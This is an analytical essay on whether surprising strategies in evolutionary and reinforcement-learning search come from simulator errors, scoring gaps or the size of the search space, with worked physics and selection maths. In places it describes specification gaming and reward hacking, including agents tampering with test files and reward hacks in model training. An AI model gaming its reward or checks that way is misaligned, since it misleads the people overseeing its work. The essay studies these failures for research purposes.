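# Simulator errors as an explanation of surprising strategies in open-ended search

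## The claim and its terms

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning let a computer find a design or a behaviour through trial and error. Both have a long record of results that their designers did not expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, recounts that Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures in 1994, some of which gained free energy from errors in the physics simulator by twitching small body parts. In 2019, agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to ride on top of boxes. Their developer, OpenAI, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies they found.

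One reaction to such stories is that they only teach us about faulty simulators, and that an agent in the physical world, or in software without such faults, would find nothing comparable to exploit. This reaction combines three versions of the claim, which need different evidence. The frequency version is that most of the celebrated surprises came from simulator errors. The reduction version is that agents in the physical world or in robust software would surprise their designers less. The difference version is that such agents would surprise their designers in other ways, whether or not they did so less often.

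Each version can be true while the other two are false. Only the frequency version is true if simulator errors caused eighty of a hundred famous surprises, but agents on real machines exploit faulty sensors and motors just as often and in much the same way. Only the reduction version is true if simulator errors explain just a few of the cases, and real robots produce fewer surprises, of the same kinds as before, because they run thousands of trials where a simulation runs millions. Only the difference version is true if simulator errors were never the main cause and software agents produce as many surprises as ever, but by tampering with test files, whereas simulated robots found odd ways to walk.

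### Search, reward and simulation

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of candidates, each with a genome, a string of numbers or instructions that encodes its body, its controller or both. The program scores every candidate with a fitness function and gives the high scorers more offspring. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance walked before the first fall. The program makes offspring by pairing genomes and adding random mutations, which may substitute, insert, delete or duplicate a piece of the code. Floreano and Keller (2010), describing the procedure for robots, note that experimenters repeat it over many generations until a stable behaviour appears. Some digital evolution has no fitness function. Self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves successfully persist.

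Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent chooses its actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that raise the long-run total reward, which is the only measure of the robot's behaviour that training uses.

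In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent or another agent that is learning at the same time. David Silver of DeepMind, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, says the system constantly tries new strategies, adopts whatever works, and builds on it, millions of times over. The reward can stay very simple. The hide-and-seek agents had only the game's objective, and *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), which reports that experiment, explains that each new strategy pressured the opposing team to adapt.

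Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new behaviours or designs. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts it with directed search, in which a program optimises an objective that the designer wrote to reflect the desired outcome. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something interesting, and the incentive is closer to a hypothesis about what drives innovation. The famous cases fit this label only loosely. Sims scored his walking creatures on their speed, which is directed search. Hide-and-seek also had a fixed reward, although the opponents kept changing the problem. In all these systems, the designers fixed how behaviour was scored but not how to achieve a high score.

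Most of them ran on a physics engine, the program that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. Simulated time advances in small jumps of length *h*, typically a hundredth of a second or less. In each jump the engine adds up the forces on every body (gravity, friction, motors, contact) and divides by the mass to get the acceleration *a*. It then updates the position *x* and the velocity *v*. The simplest rule for doing so is Euler's method, which Sims used at first:

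*x*(new) = *x* + *h* · *v*

*v*(new) = *v* + *h* · *a*

The engine also checks which bodies overlap after the jump, and pushes them apart. Then the cycle starts again.

Euler's method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, which they rarely are. For example, a weight oscillating on a frictionless spring at *ω* radians per second should keep the same energy, but the rule above multiplies its energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at every step. With *ω* = 10 and a step of *h* = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows 2.7-fold in one simulated second. With a step one tenth as long, it grows by about 10%. The shorter step reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, and it takes ten times as much computing.

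### Surprise as a fact about the designers

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether the expectations come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They stress that surprise is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. The same behaviour can therefore surprise one team and not another, and the amount of surprise can fall with no change to the simulator, because designers have read about earlier cases. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though first runs in a new simulation still sometimes surprise them. A fair test of the reduction version would have to compare designers of similar experience, so that their learning is not mistaken for an effect of the environment.

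Surprise is also hard to measure. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often practitioners are surprised, and mention physiological measurements of experimenters at work as an expensive alternative. Their own evidence consists of experimenters' self-reports.

They also warn their readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Many of the anecdotes have a clear explanation, and a reader who has just learned it may wonder how anyone failed to see the result coming. The title of Improbable Research's short notice of the collection, *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), expresses this reaction. Hindsight probably helps the deflationary view in particular, because a simulator error has an unusually complete explanation, such as a wrong line of code or a step that was too long, which makes the behaviour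 look inevitable.

### Five sources and a test to separate them

An unexpected behaviour can have any of these sources:

- A simulator error is a departure from the physics or rules that the programmers meant the simulator to compute, through numerical error or a coding fault. The spring that gains energy is an example.
- A modelling omission is something real that the simulator leaves out by design, such as the delay between a command to a motor and the motor's response. The engine solves its equations correctly, but the equations are incomplete.
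- An unforeseen permitted move is one that the designers' own rules allow, though they did not think of it.
- A scoring gap is a difference between what the reward measures and what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, retell an experiment in which the agent was to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent simply turned the block over.
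- A valid surprise breaks no rule, exploits no error and does what the designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues report on digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients but had no means of sensing its end. The experimenters expected even the best of them to overshoot by a step. In one run the organisms evolved a step counter and stopped exactly where the trail did.

Researchers can tell these apart with a repair test, in which they correct one suspected cause, change nothing else, and see whether the strategy still works. In an invented example, designers reward a simulated robot for crossing a room as quickly as possible. They expect the walk to take ten seconds, but the clock stops after three. When they watch the video, they might find any of the following.

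| What the robot does | Source | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its foot vibrates against the floor and gains energy at every time step | Simulator error | Make the time step much shorter | The robot barely moves |
| Its legs reverse direction instantly, as no real motor could | Modelling omission | Add the lag of a real motor | The robot stumbles |
| It climbs on an office chair and pushes off from the wall | Unforeseen permitted move | None in the physics; the designers can only ban the chair | The ride survives a shorter step and realistic motors |
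| It throws a loose panel across the finishing line | Scoring gap | Stop the clock only when the robot itself arrives | The throw still succeeds but earns nothing |
| It cartwheels | Valid surprise | All of the above | It still takes three seconds, and the designers are pleased |

When designers repair a simulator error to test whether it caused a strategy, they should check that an ordinary walking policy survives the same repair, because a policy closely adapted to one simulator may fail after any change. They also have to decide whether to rerun the old policy or train a new one. Rerunning the old policy shows what the strategy depended on, which bears on the frequency version. Training a new one shows what search finds once the cause is gone, which is evidence about reduction and difference. A strategy may also have two causes. If the vibrating foot needs both a long time step and a motor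 without lag, either repair will stop it, and a count that assigns one cause to each story will be misleading.

Telling a scoring gap from a valid surprise also requires asking the designers what they wanted, because no repair can separate the two. Krakovna and colleagues put desirable and undesirable novel solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish them. Their example of a desirable one is Move 37, with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol. The chair ride is a borderline case, which the designers could call a valid surprise if they cared only about speed, or a gap in the reward if they wanted a robot that walks.

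Other authors classify these cases differently. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they consider a robot to be gaming the specification whether it exploits a simulator error or a badly chosen reward. Dharna and colleagues separate anecdotes about flawed objectives from those about weaknesses in the environment. Their second group still mixes errors with omissions and permitted moves, which the deflationary claim requires us to distinguish.

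### What "bug" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "bug", which writers use for simulator errors, modelling omissions and unforeseen permitted moves. They group these together because all three can look on video like motion that should be impossible, and a programmer can stop all three by editing the environment.

Dharna and colleagues, for example, call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, yet they quote OpenAI's explanation that the agents' control scheme let them apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. If the simulator computes the effect of that force correctly, it has made no error. Two readers on the forum Hubski disagreed over the same point. bhrgunatha suspected "a modelling bug" and asked how the agents could move a box while they were on top of it. am_Unition replied that only the consistency of the physics across the runs really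 mattered. bhrgunatha was comparing the simulation with the real world, while am_Unition was comparing it with itself. A move that the simulator permits can be unrealistic and still be consistent with the simulator's own physics.

Game developers use "exploit" in a similar way. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word for a class of bug that gives a player an unfair advantage, such as being able to walk through a wall that has no collision mesh (the invisible shape the engine uses to determine where an object is solid). In that example, the engine may work perfectly, and the bug may exist because a level designer forgot to add the mesh.

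Retellings also use the word "bug" for gaps in scoring. Some of Sims's early walking creatures were tall and rigid, and reached a high speed by falling over. A blog post, *The creative evolution of digital organisms* (2019), attributes this to a bug in the physics engine. Lehman and colleagues classify the same creatures under misspecified fitness functions. Their description is better, because a tall object really does pick up speed as it falls, and the score rewarded speed.

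This distinction matters when we use the frequency of "bugs" to estimate how many surprising strategies would disappear in the physical world. Moving to the physical world removes simulator errors and modelling omissions, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen score, and the designers' rules may still permit things they never considered. A count of "bugs" that includes the falling creatures, which exploited a badly chosen score, will therefore overstate how many surprising strategies the move would eliminate.

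### Who makes the claim

Some sources make part of the claim in passing. In University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor recalls a student's evolved robot that flew away through a bug in the simulator, and describes the Lehman collection as remarkable cases of "this kind of glitch exploiting". This is the frequency version of the claim, and the collection does not support it. Exploited bugs are one of its four categories, and Lehman and colleagues think that divergence between the score and the intention is likely the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. Although this is an expert judgement rather than a count, it is evidence against the frequency version.

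For software, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) comes close to the reduction version in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Mowshowitz urges developers to clean their training environments so that reward hacks (ways of collecting the reward without doing the task) do not work. The aim is to prevent the misaligned behaviour that a model picks up from successful hacking, and Mowshowitz reports that this harm is roughly halved when hacking fails half the time. Fewer surprises would be a plausible by-product, but Mowshowitz does not argue for that.

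Lehman and colleagues also report an older dismissal, that digital evolution cannot inform biology because "it is only a simulation". They have met it mostly in informal conversations and exchanges with reviewers. This objection is about whether simulations are relevant to living things, and someone can hold it without having any view about bugs.

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) draws the opposite lesson from the same anecdotes. It claims that the rule-breaking of genetic algorithms covers every category of failure and suggests "a path towards unbounded risk". This goes too far in the other direction, because a wide variety of failures is little evidence of how bad any of them could get.

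Nobody appears to defend the strong form of the claim, that simulator errors caused nearly all the surprises and that agents would produce few without them. Krakovna and colleagues state it most clearly, though they reject it. They describe a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and allow that such examples may at first seem irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs". They answer that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", in which the designers made a false assumption about the environment, and that designers of real systems make such assumptions too. For example, the designers of a traffic-optimisation system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities that a sufficiently clever agent could discover.

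I think the answer is right about what can happen, but the traffic system is hypothetical and doesn't show how often it would happen. Someone could accept the whole answer and still hold the frequency version of the claim, that most of the celebrated cases came from broken simulators.

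## Why search finds simulator errors, and why it can surprise without them

If simulator errors caused most of the famous surprises, a search must be able to find such errors easily and gain a lot from them. The error that makes a spring gain energy under Euler's method meets both conditions, and we can show why with a few lines of algebra.

### How a small error becomes free energy

Take a weight of unit mass on a frictionless spring, which pulls it back with acceleration −*ω*²*x*. Its energy is

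*E* = ½*v*² + ½*ω*²*x*²

Euler's method computes the new position and the new velocity from the old values of both. When we put the new values into the energy formula, the position update contributes a term +*hω*²*xv* and the velocity update contributes −*hω*²*xv*. These cancel, which leaves

*E*(new) = *E* · (1 + *ω*²*h*²)

The extra term is always positive, so the error never averages out over a swing. The term also grows with the square of the frequency. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the growth per second is about 1% at *ω* = 1, 2.7-fold at *ω* = 10, and roughly 5,500-fold at *ω* = 30, which is about five swings a second.

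A swimming creature also loses energy to the water. If drag slows the weight by *c* · *v*, each step multiplies the energy by roughly 1 − *ch* + *ω*²*h*², and the motion grows whenever *ω*²*h* is larger than *c*. With *c* = 0.5 per second, a real swing loses about 39% of its energy every second. The simulated swing does too at *ω* = 1, but at *ω* = 10 it gains 65%. A designer who tested the simulator only with slow movements would miss the error. Lehman and colleagues note that Euler's method worked well for typical motion in Sims's simulator, where the swimmers got their free energy by twitching small parts quickly. Small parts work well for this because a weight *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* oscillates at √(*k*/*m*), so a lighter part oscillates faster.

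Evolution can use this error without any information about the integrator. A mutation that makes a limb beat slightly faster yields a little more free energy, a higher speed and more offspring. The next mutation starts from the faster limb, and the score rises at every stage. An error that required an exact combination of values would be much harder to find, and the next mutation would probably disrupt that combination.

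Changing the order of the two updates removes the drift. The semi-implicit Euler method updates the velocity first and then moves the weight at the new velocity:

*v*(new) = *v* − *h* · *ω*²*x*

*x*(new) = *x* + *h* · *v*(new)

The quantity *v*² + *ω*²*x*² − *hω*²*xv* now stays exactly constant. The magnitude of its last term is at most *ωh*/2 times the sum of the first two, so the true energy oscillates around a fixed value instead of climbing. At *ω* = 10 and *h* = 0.01, it varies by about 5% either way.

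DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, part of the manual for a physics engine used in robotics, gives this order as the default. With this method, the computed motion grows without bound when *ωh* exceeds 2, which at a step of 0.01 seconds means an *ω* above 200 radians per second. The manual warns that large steps make instability more likely with stiff springs and with high-gain controllers, which act like stiff springs because they respond to a small position error with a large force. A search that can shrink a body part or raise a gain can push *ω* towards the limit. MuJoCo, the physics engine used for hide-and-seek, has an optional integrator that keeps stiff elements stable at any step size. But a stable method can still compute the wrong motion, because stability only keeps the numbers from growing without bound.

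### Bodies that sink into each other

Contact can create energy even when the integrator handles springs well. A body moving downward at 5 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the engine checks for overlap only after each step, a body that starts just above the floor can end the step almost 5 centimetres inside it without having slowed down.

Some engines treat the overlap as a compressed spring. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an overlap of 5 centimetres stores ½ · 10,000 · 0.05² = 12.5 joules. A real spring would have taken that energy from the body's motion as it compressed, but the simulated body reached the same depth at full speed. A one-kilogram body dropped from about 1.3 metres would therefore still have its 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, and the spring would add another 12.5 on the way out. It would bounce to about 2.5 metres, even if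 the engine computed the rest of the bounce exactly.

Other engines correct velocities instead. *Game Physics* (2013), a programming tutorial, explains that cancelling the velocity at which two bodies approach stops them from sinking further but doesn't push them apart. A common remedy, Baumgarte stabilisation, adds a separating velocity, which introduces "just a little bit of energy". Both the velocity and the energy depend on the depth of the overlap. To remove a fifth of a 5-centimetre overlap in one step of 0.01 seconds, the bodies have to separate at 1 metre per second. If they were at rest before, this motion comes from the correction, not from a motor or a fall. A creature that can repeatedly sink into the ground can gain this energy each time, as did some soft robots that Lehman and colleagues describe.

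### What selection does to errors

Search also compares thousands of candidates, and the comparison itself favours those whose errors happen to raise the score. Write the measured score as

*s* = *p* + *e*

where *p* is what the candidate would have scored if the simulator had computed the intended physics, and *e* is the simulator error. We measure all three from the average of the population. If *p* and *e* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected error in a candidate that scores *s* is

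E[*e* | *s*] = *s* · var(*e*) / (var(*p*) + var(*e*))

For normal variables, the best estimate of *e* from *s* is a straight line with slope cov(*e*, *s*)/var(*s*). Since *p* and *e* are independent, cov(*e*, *s*) equals var(*e*).

If error and performance have equal variances, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, even though the errors average zero over all candidates. If error's standard deviation is a tenth of performance's, the share is 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Trying more candidates increases the winner's lead over the average, from about 2.5 standard deviations for the best of a hundred to about 4.9 for the best of a million, but does not change the share of that lead that is error.

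A scoring gap adds to the score in the same way. Lehman and colleagues compare such gaps to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to raise it. Let *p* now stand for how well a strategy does what the designers wanted, and add a term *g* for the gap between that and the reward. If *p*, *g* and *e* are independent and normal, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. With standard deviations of 1 for *p*, 0.5 for *g* and 0.1 for *e*, about 79% of the lead comes from *p*, 20% from the scoring gap and less than 1% from the simulator.

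Simulator errors would be the main source of surprise in such a system only if *e* varied more than *g* and also outweighed the unexpected part of *p*. That part includes the valid surprises and any permitted moves the designers accept.

### Rare, large errors and longer search

Many simulators are nearly exact for ordinary motion but badly wrong in a few unusual cases, so a normal distribution describes their errors poorly. The same is true of learned simulators, which are least reliable in states that their training recordings did not cover.

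Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a glitch worth 20 standard deviations of performance, and the simulator is exact for all the others. The standard deviation of the error is then only 0.2 times that of performance, and the normal formula would attribute about 4% of the winner's lead to error. For a search over 100 candidates, that figure is too high, because there is a 99% chance that none of them has the glitch. In a search over 100,000, about ten candidates have it. The best candidate without the glitch is about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, while the winner is about 21.5 above it, and 93% of the winner's lead is error.

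Longer search therefore favours whichever term has the heavier tail, meaning more frequent extreme values. This supports the frequency version wherever physics limits true performance but nothing limits the error. For example, a robot's motors and its grip on the floor limit its real speed, while the energy of the Euler spring grows exponentially. But if the error is always small and a few unusual strategies are far better than the rest, a longer search will find more valid surprises.

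Real searches also build new candidates from the best earlier ones, whereas the formula treats every candidate as a separate draw. If the best fifth of a population of 300 each leave five offspring, and all the offspring of a candidate that exploits a glitch inherit the exploit, that candidate's descendants can fill the population in four generations. Further mutations then improve the exploit. The formula will therefore understate the role of simulator errors when offspring can inherit and improve ways of exploiting them.

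Repeated testing helps only if the error changes from one trial to the next. Averaging *k* such trials divides var(*e*) by *k*. If an integrator makes the same mistake in every trial, the average will be as wrong as the first result.

### Surprise without simulator errors

In Go, *e* is zero because there is no physics to simulate and a program can apply the rules exactly. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned through self-play for 40 days. It rediscovered the *joseki*, the corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, and then dropped some of them in favour of its own variations, which top players now study.

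Dharna and colleagues also report that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from standard laboratory components. The aim was to entangle photons, or link their states, in as many dimensions as possible. Krenn allowed enough components for two photon pairs with three correlated states each, and wrongly assumed that 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions was the upper limit. The program found an arrangement with ten, and the simulation was correct. After several days of discussion with an adviser, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment of the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about.

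Cases like these support a rival explanation, that surprise comes mainly from the size of the space the program searches. Dharna and colleagues argue that search can cover spaces "too large or unintuitive for humans to explore effectively". An agent that picks one of five actions at each of a hundred steps has about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible sequences. Designers think of a handful of strategies before they start. If they anticipate ten of the 10,000 distinct strategies that a search tries, and those ten are no better than the others on average, the chance that the winner is one of the ten is one in a thousand.

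That assumption underrates the designers, who know a good deal about how animals walk or how people play a game. Their ten ideas will usually be much better than average, and the search will often confirm one of them. Still, the model shows that surprises can be frequent even in a faultless simulator if the designers' intuitions are weak, and that trying more strategies will produce more of them.

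### Programs that have to be run

Lehman and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the rival account. They say an algorithm can surprise its own author because, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The classic example is the halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, extend this kind of result to evolving systems. They model evolution as a deterministic program that computes the system's state at any time from its starting state. In their basic definition, the system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. A program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order would pass this test under some measures of complexity,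 which seems too easy. They therefore define a strong form, in which complexity also never falls significantly, and use measures that give low values to random strings.

Under these definitions, they prove that every strongly open-ended system is undecidable. No general procedure can find such a system's complex states in advance. The proof applies to a system that follows its rules perfectly and whose starting state we know completely, so the unpredictability does not come from faulty physics.

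However, the theorem has limited relevance to the disputed cases. It assumes infinitely many possible states, but a computer has finite memory, and a deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself. It also concerns endless runs, while the famous experiments stopped after a limited number of generations or games. Most importantly, an unpredictable outcome need not be surprising. For example, nobody is surprised by the next output of a good random number generator, even though it can't be predicted.

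Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, show how much can remain predictable. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change by a fixed rule based on the values of the cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded part of the information in each block, and looked for a rule that predicted the blocks directly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules.

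For example, rule 146 looks random cell by cell. If we group its cells in threes and record only whether all three are 1, a very simple rule describes how the large structures decay. The method even works for rule 110, which can carry out any computation and has no general shortcut, although one of its block descriptions is trivial because every pattern vanishes after a single step.

Designers usually have only coarse expectations. They expect a robot to walk at about a certain speed, but they don't predict the angle of each joint. They can't know the joint angles without running the program step by step, but that doesn't imply that the robot will do something other than walk.

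### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues give a less formal reason to expect surprises, which they call a "fundamental tension between creativity and control". They compare the designer of an open-ended search to an economic regulator or a research funder. Small changes in the starting conditions can have large effects much later. Tighter rules would make the outcome more predictable but might also prevent the discoveries the designer set up the search to make.

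Besides scoring gaps, they describe a second way that a search can depart from its designers' intentions. Agents that learn may acquire goals that differ from the incentive driving the search. In their biological example, evolution favoured survival and reproduction through desires that humans can now satisfy while using birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so an evolving population can respond well to direction. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads caused ecological havoc without solving it, a surprise that involved no simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that designers could predict and use, and they think existing evidence cannot settle whether the tension can be resolved.

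Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) put the argument more strongly in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, calling open-ended AI "necessarily unpredictable". They define an open-ended system as one that is both novel and learnable. It is novel if, no matter when an observer's predictive model is frozen, every later output is eventually followed by one that the frozen model predicts even less well. It is learnable if observers who have seen more of its history predict its future outputs better.

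The unpredictability follows directly from the first part of the definition. If a system stopped becoming less predictable to an observer whose knowledge is fixed, it would no longer count as open-ended, so the argument cannot establish whether any real system meets the definition. The second part of the definition also weakens the conclusion, because real designers keep watching and learning.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to the famous cases. Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended AI with traditional reinforcement learning, where the reward function helps people predict what an agent will do. Sims's walkers and the hide-and-seek agents both had an explicit reward but still surprised their designers. Either the reward function helps less than Sheth and colleagues suggest, or something else, such as simulator errors, explains those surprises.

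### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts lead to different predictions, which experiments can test.

| Experiment | If simulator errors are the main source | If the size of the search space is the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the suspected error and rerun the old policy | The strategy fails | The strategy works about as well as before |
| Correct the known errors and train a new policy | The designers recognise most of what they see | New surprises appear about as often |
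| Move the policy to a second engine with the same rules and reward | Most of its lead over ordinary policies disappears | Most of its lead survives |
| Search for longer in an exact environment, such as a board game | Surprises remain rare | Surprises accumulate |
| Run the same number of trials on a physical machine | Surprises become rarer | Surprises are as common, or more so |

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment with two engines as a cheap substitute for testing on real robots. They would train agents in the less accurate simulator and then test them in the more accurate one. The selection formula suggests a further use for it. If the two engines have independent errors, candidates that scored *s* in the first will score on average

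*s* · var(*p*) / (var(*p*) + var(*e*))

in the second, where *e* is the error of the first engine. A winner that loses half of its lead in the move probably owed about half of it to error. Scoring gaps move with the reward, so they stay in *p* here. The result is misleading if the engines share a fault or an omission. Two engines that both leave out motor lag will agree on a gait that no real robot could perform.

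They also propose running a search for a while and then splitting it into copies that continue with different random numbers. The copies should converge on a large error if it dominates the scores, but diverge if many good strategies are available. This is weaker evidence, because the copies may also converge on a valid strategy that is much better than the rest.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for search in the physical world. The reduction version of the claim assumes that search has less to exploit in the real world than in a simulator. Dharna and colleagues expect the reverse, because wiring, stray signals, laboratory conditions and people can all affect a score outside a simulator. They expect designers to find the weak points "even harder to predict and diagnose". They base this prediction largely on one evolved circuit. A fair comparison of physical and simulated search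 would have to use the same number of trials for each, because fewer trials alone would make surprises rarer.

Both accounts can be right, since a larger search space contains more good ideas and also more ways to trigger an error. Their relative importance depends on two things that can't be derived from theory. The first is how large the errors are and how often extreme ones occur, which researchers have to measure because it varies with the engine, the time step and the task. The second is how many strategies the designers had thought of beforehand, which they rarely record. The undecidability theorem doesn't settle the question, because it is compatible with a surprise in every run and with a surprise in one run in a thousand.

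## Evolved creatures and machines in faulty simulated physics

Some of Karl Sims's creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, while others exploited a badly chosen score even though the physics worked correctly. Each creature was made of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a network of small computing elements that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The program evolved the body and the network together. A typical run had 300 creatures per generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tested at most 30,000 candidates.

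### Twitching limbs and colliding corners

The swimmers that twitched small body parts gained their energy from the drift of Euler's method. Retellings usually omit that the simulator Sims described in print in 1994 used a different integrator, a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the acceleration at several points within each step. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the energy error per step then depends on the sixth power of *ωh* instead of the square. At *ω* = 10 and *h* = 0.01, the error falls from 1% to roughly a millionth of 1%. The method also estimates its own error and shortens the step when the estimate is too high. Faster twitching therefore leads to a more accurate calculation, which removes most of its advantage.

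The jumpers exploited a different fault. Lehman and colleagues report that when a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Other creatures grew limbs like paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. This is impossible in real physics, because two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so their collision alone can't move the body's centre of mass. In the published version, the simulator shortens the time step whenever two parts would otherwise overlap by more than a set tolerance.

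Both cases are simulator errors. Sims drew a general lesson from them, warning that energy leaks and even rounding errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a web page for a short film of the results, also points to a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

After the repairs, Sims still got a wide variety of behaviour. Some swimmers paddled with one or more pairs of flippers, and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, while others rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Jumping produced fewer strategies, all simple. Sims thought that some of the ways of moving would have been difficult to invent or build by design. This is some evidence that a corrected simulator can still produce many surprises, although Sims didn't record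 which of the later creatures were unexpected.

### Tall creatures that fell over

Sims scored the walking creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid towers that toppled. When a rigid tower tips over around its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height. The centre of a 10-metre tower therefore moves 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the test, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Some creatures also somersaulted to go further.

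The fall was correct physics, so a better integrator would not have made it less rewarding. The gap was in the scoring, and Sims closed it without changing the physics of the test. He added a phase before the test, with no friction or muscle forces, that lasted until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable minimum. Scoring began only after this phase, so the towers could still fall, but falling no longer raised their score.

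Sims saw the same strategy in a second experiment, in which two creatures competed for a cube and were scored on how close each was to it after eight seconds. A tall creature could fall onto the cube. Sims again let the bodies settle first, and also started each creature behind a sloping plane, so that taller ones began further back. Some of the later creatures still reached out and fell forward onto the cube. The most successful ones knocked it aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

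Peter Krčah found two more gaps of this kind while breeding creatures to jump, on a different simulation platform. Krčah first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krčah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, and some creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air as it turned over. A pole a little over 70 centimetres long would be enough to improve the result tenfold.

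Sims had scored jumpers on the height of their lowest part. If the program updates which part is lowest at every moment, the somersault earns almost nothing, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air. The two scores differ by a few words in the definition, which have nothing to do with the physics engine.

The falling tower also appeared in a hobbyist's project. *Genetic Robots* reports that the first machines to succeed were tall sticks that fell over, and that adjusting the goals led only to other kinds of cheating. It recommends ignoring the first part of each trial, which is close to what Sims did. Three separately built systems produced nearly the same trick. They are unlikely to share a coding fault, but all of them simulated gravity and rewarded some consequence of falling.

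### Sims's experiment on a commercial engine

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. They found both simulator errors and scoring gaps in the same project, which allows a comparison of the effort each required.

With a time step of 0.05 seconds, some creatures evolved movements whose forces were too large for the engine to resolve. Numerical errors built up until the engine computed wrong velocities and the creature exploded, its body parts flying off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when there were too many, or when the speeds showed that the creature had already exploded. These checks discarded the creatures that caused the errors but did not change the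 physics. Taylor and Massey expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks, whichever engine it used.

The gaps in scoring took more work to fix. When the score was the distance that a creature's centre of mass moved, some swimmers gave a single push and drifted to a halt, as a real object in water would. They scored better than most of the random creatures in the first generations, and the population often failed to evolve past them. Giving more weight to movement late in the test, as Sims had done, helped only partly. Other creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, including how far the body part that moved least had travelled, and concluded that even a simple behaviour usually requires considerable experimentation with the score.

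An accurate engine would have prevented the explosions, but the single push and the unfolding would have worked just as well. The project thus supports the reduction version for the explosions and contradicts it for the push and the unfolding.

Thomas Ray, who evolved creatures with the same engine, deliberately kept some of the errors. He chose the parents of each generation by eye, and selected creatures whose parts sometimes flew apart but always returned to their proper places. Ray wanted this behaviour even though it depended on a simulator error, so such errors aren't always failures.

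### Soft robots and the length of the time step

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of small soft cells. Each cell was one of four materials: two kinds of muscle that swelled and shrank in opposite phases, a soft filler, and a stiff material that acted like bone. A robot could have up to 1,000 cells in the standard setting, and its score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles.

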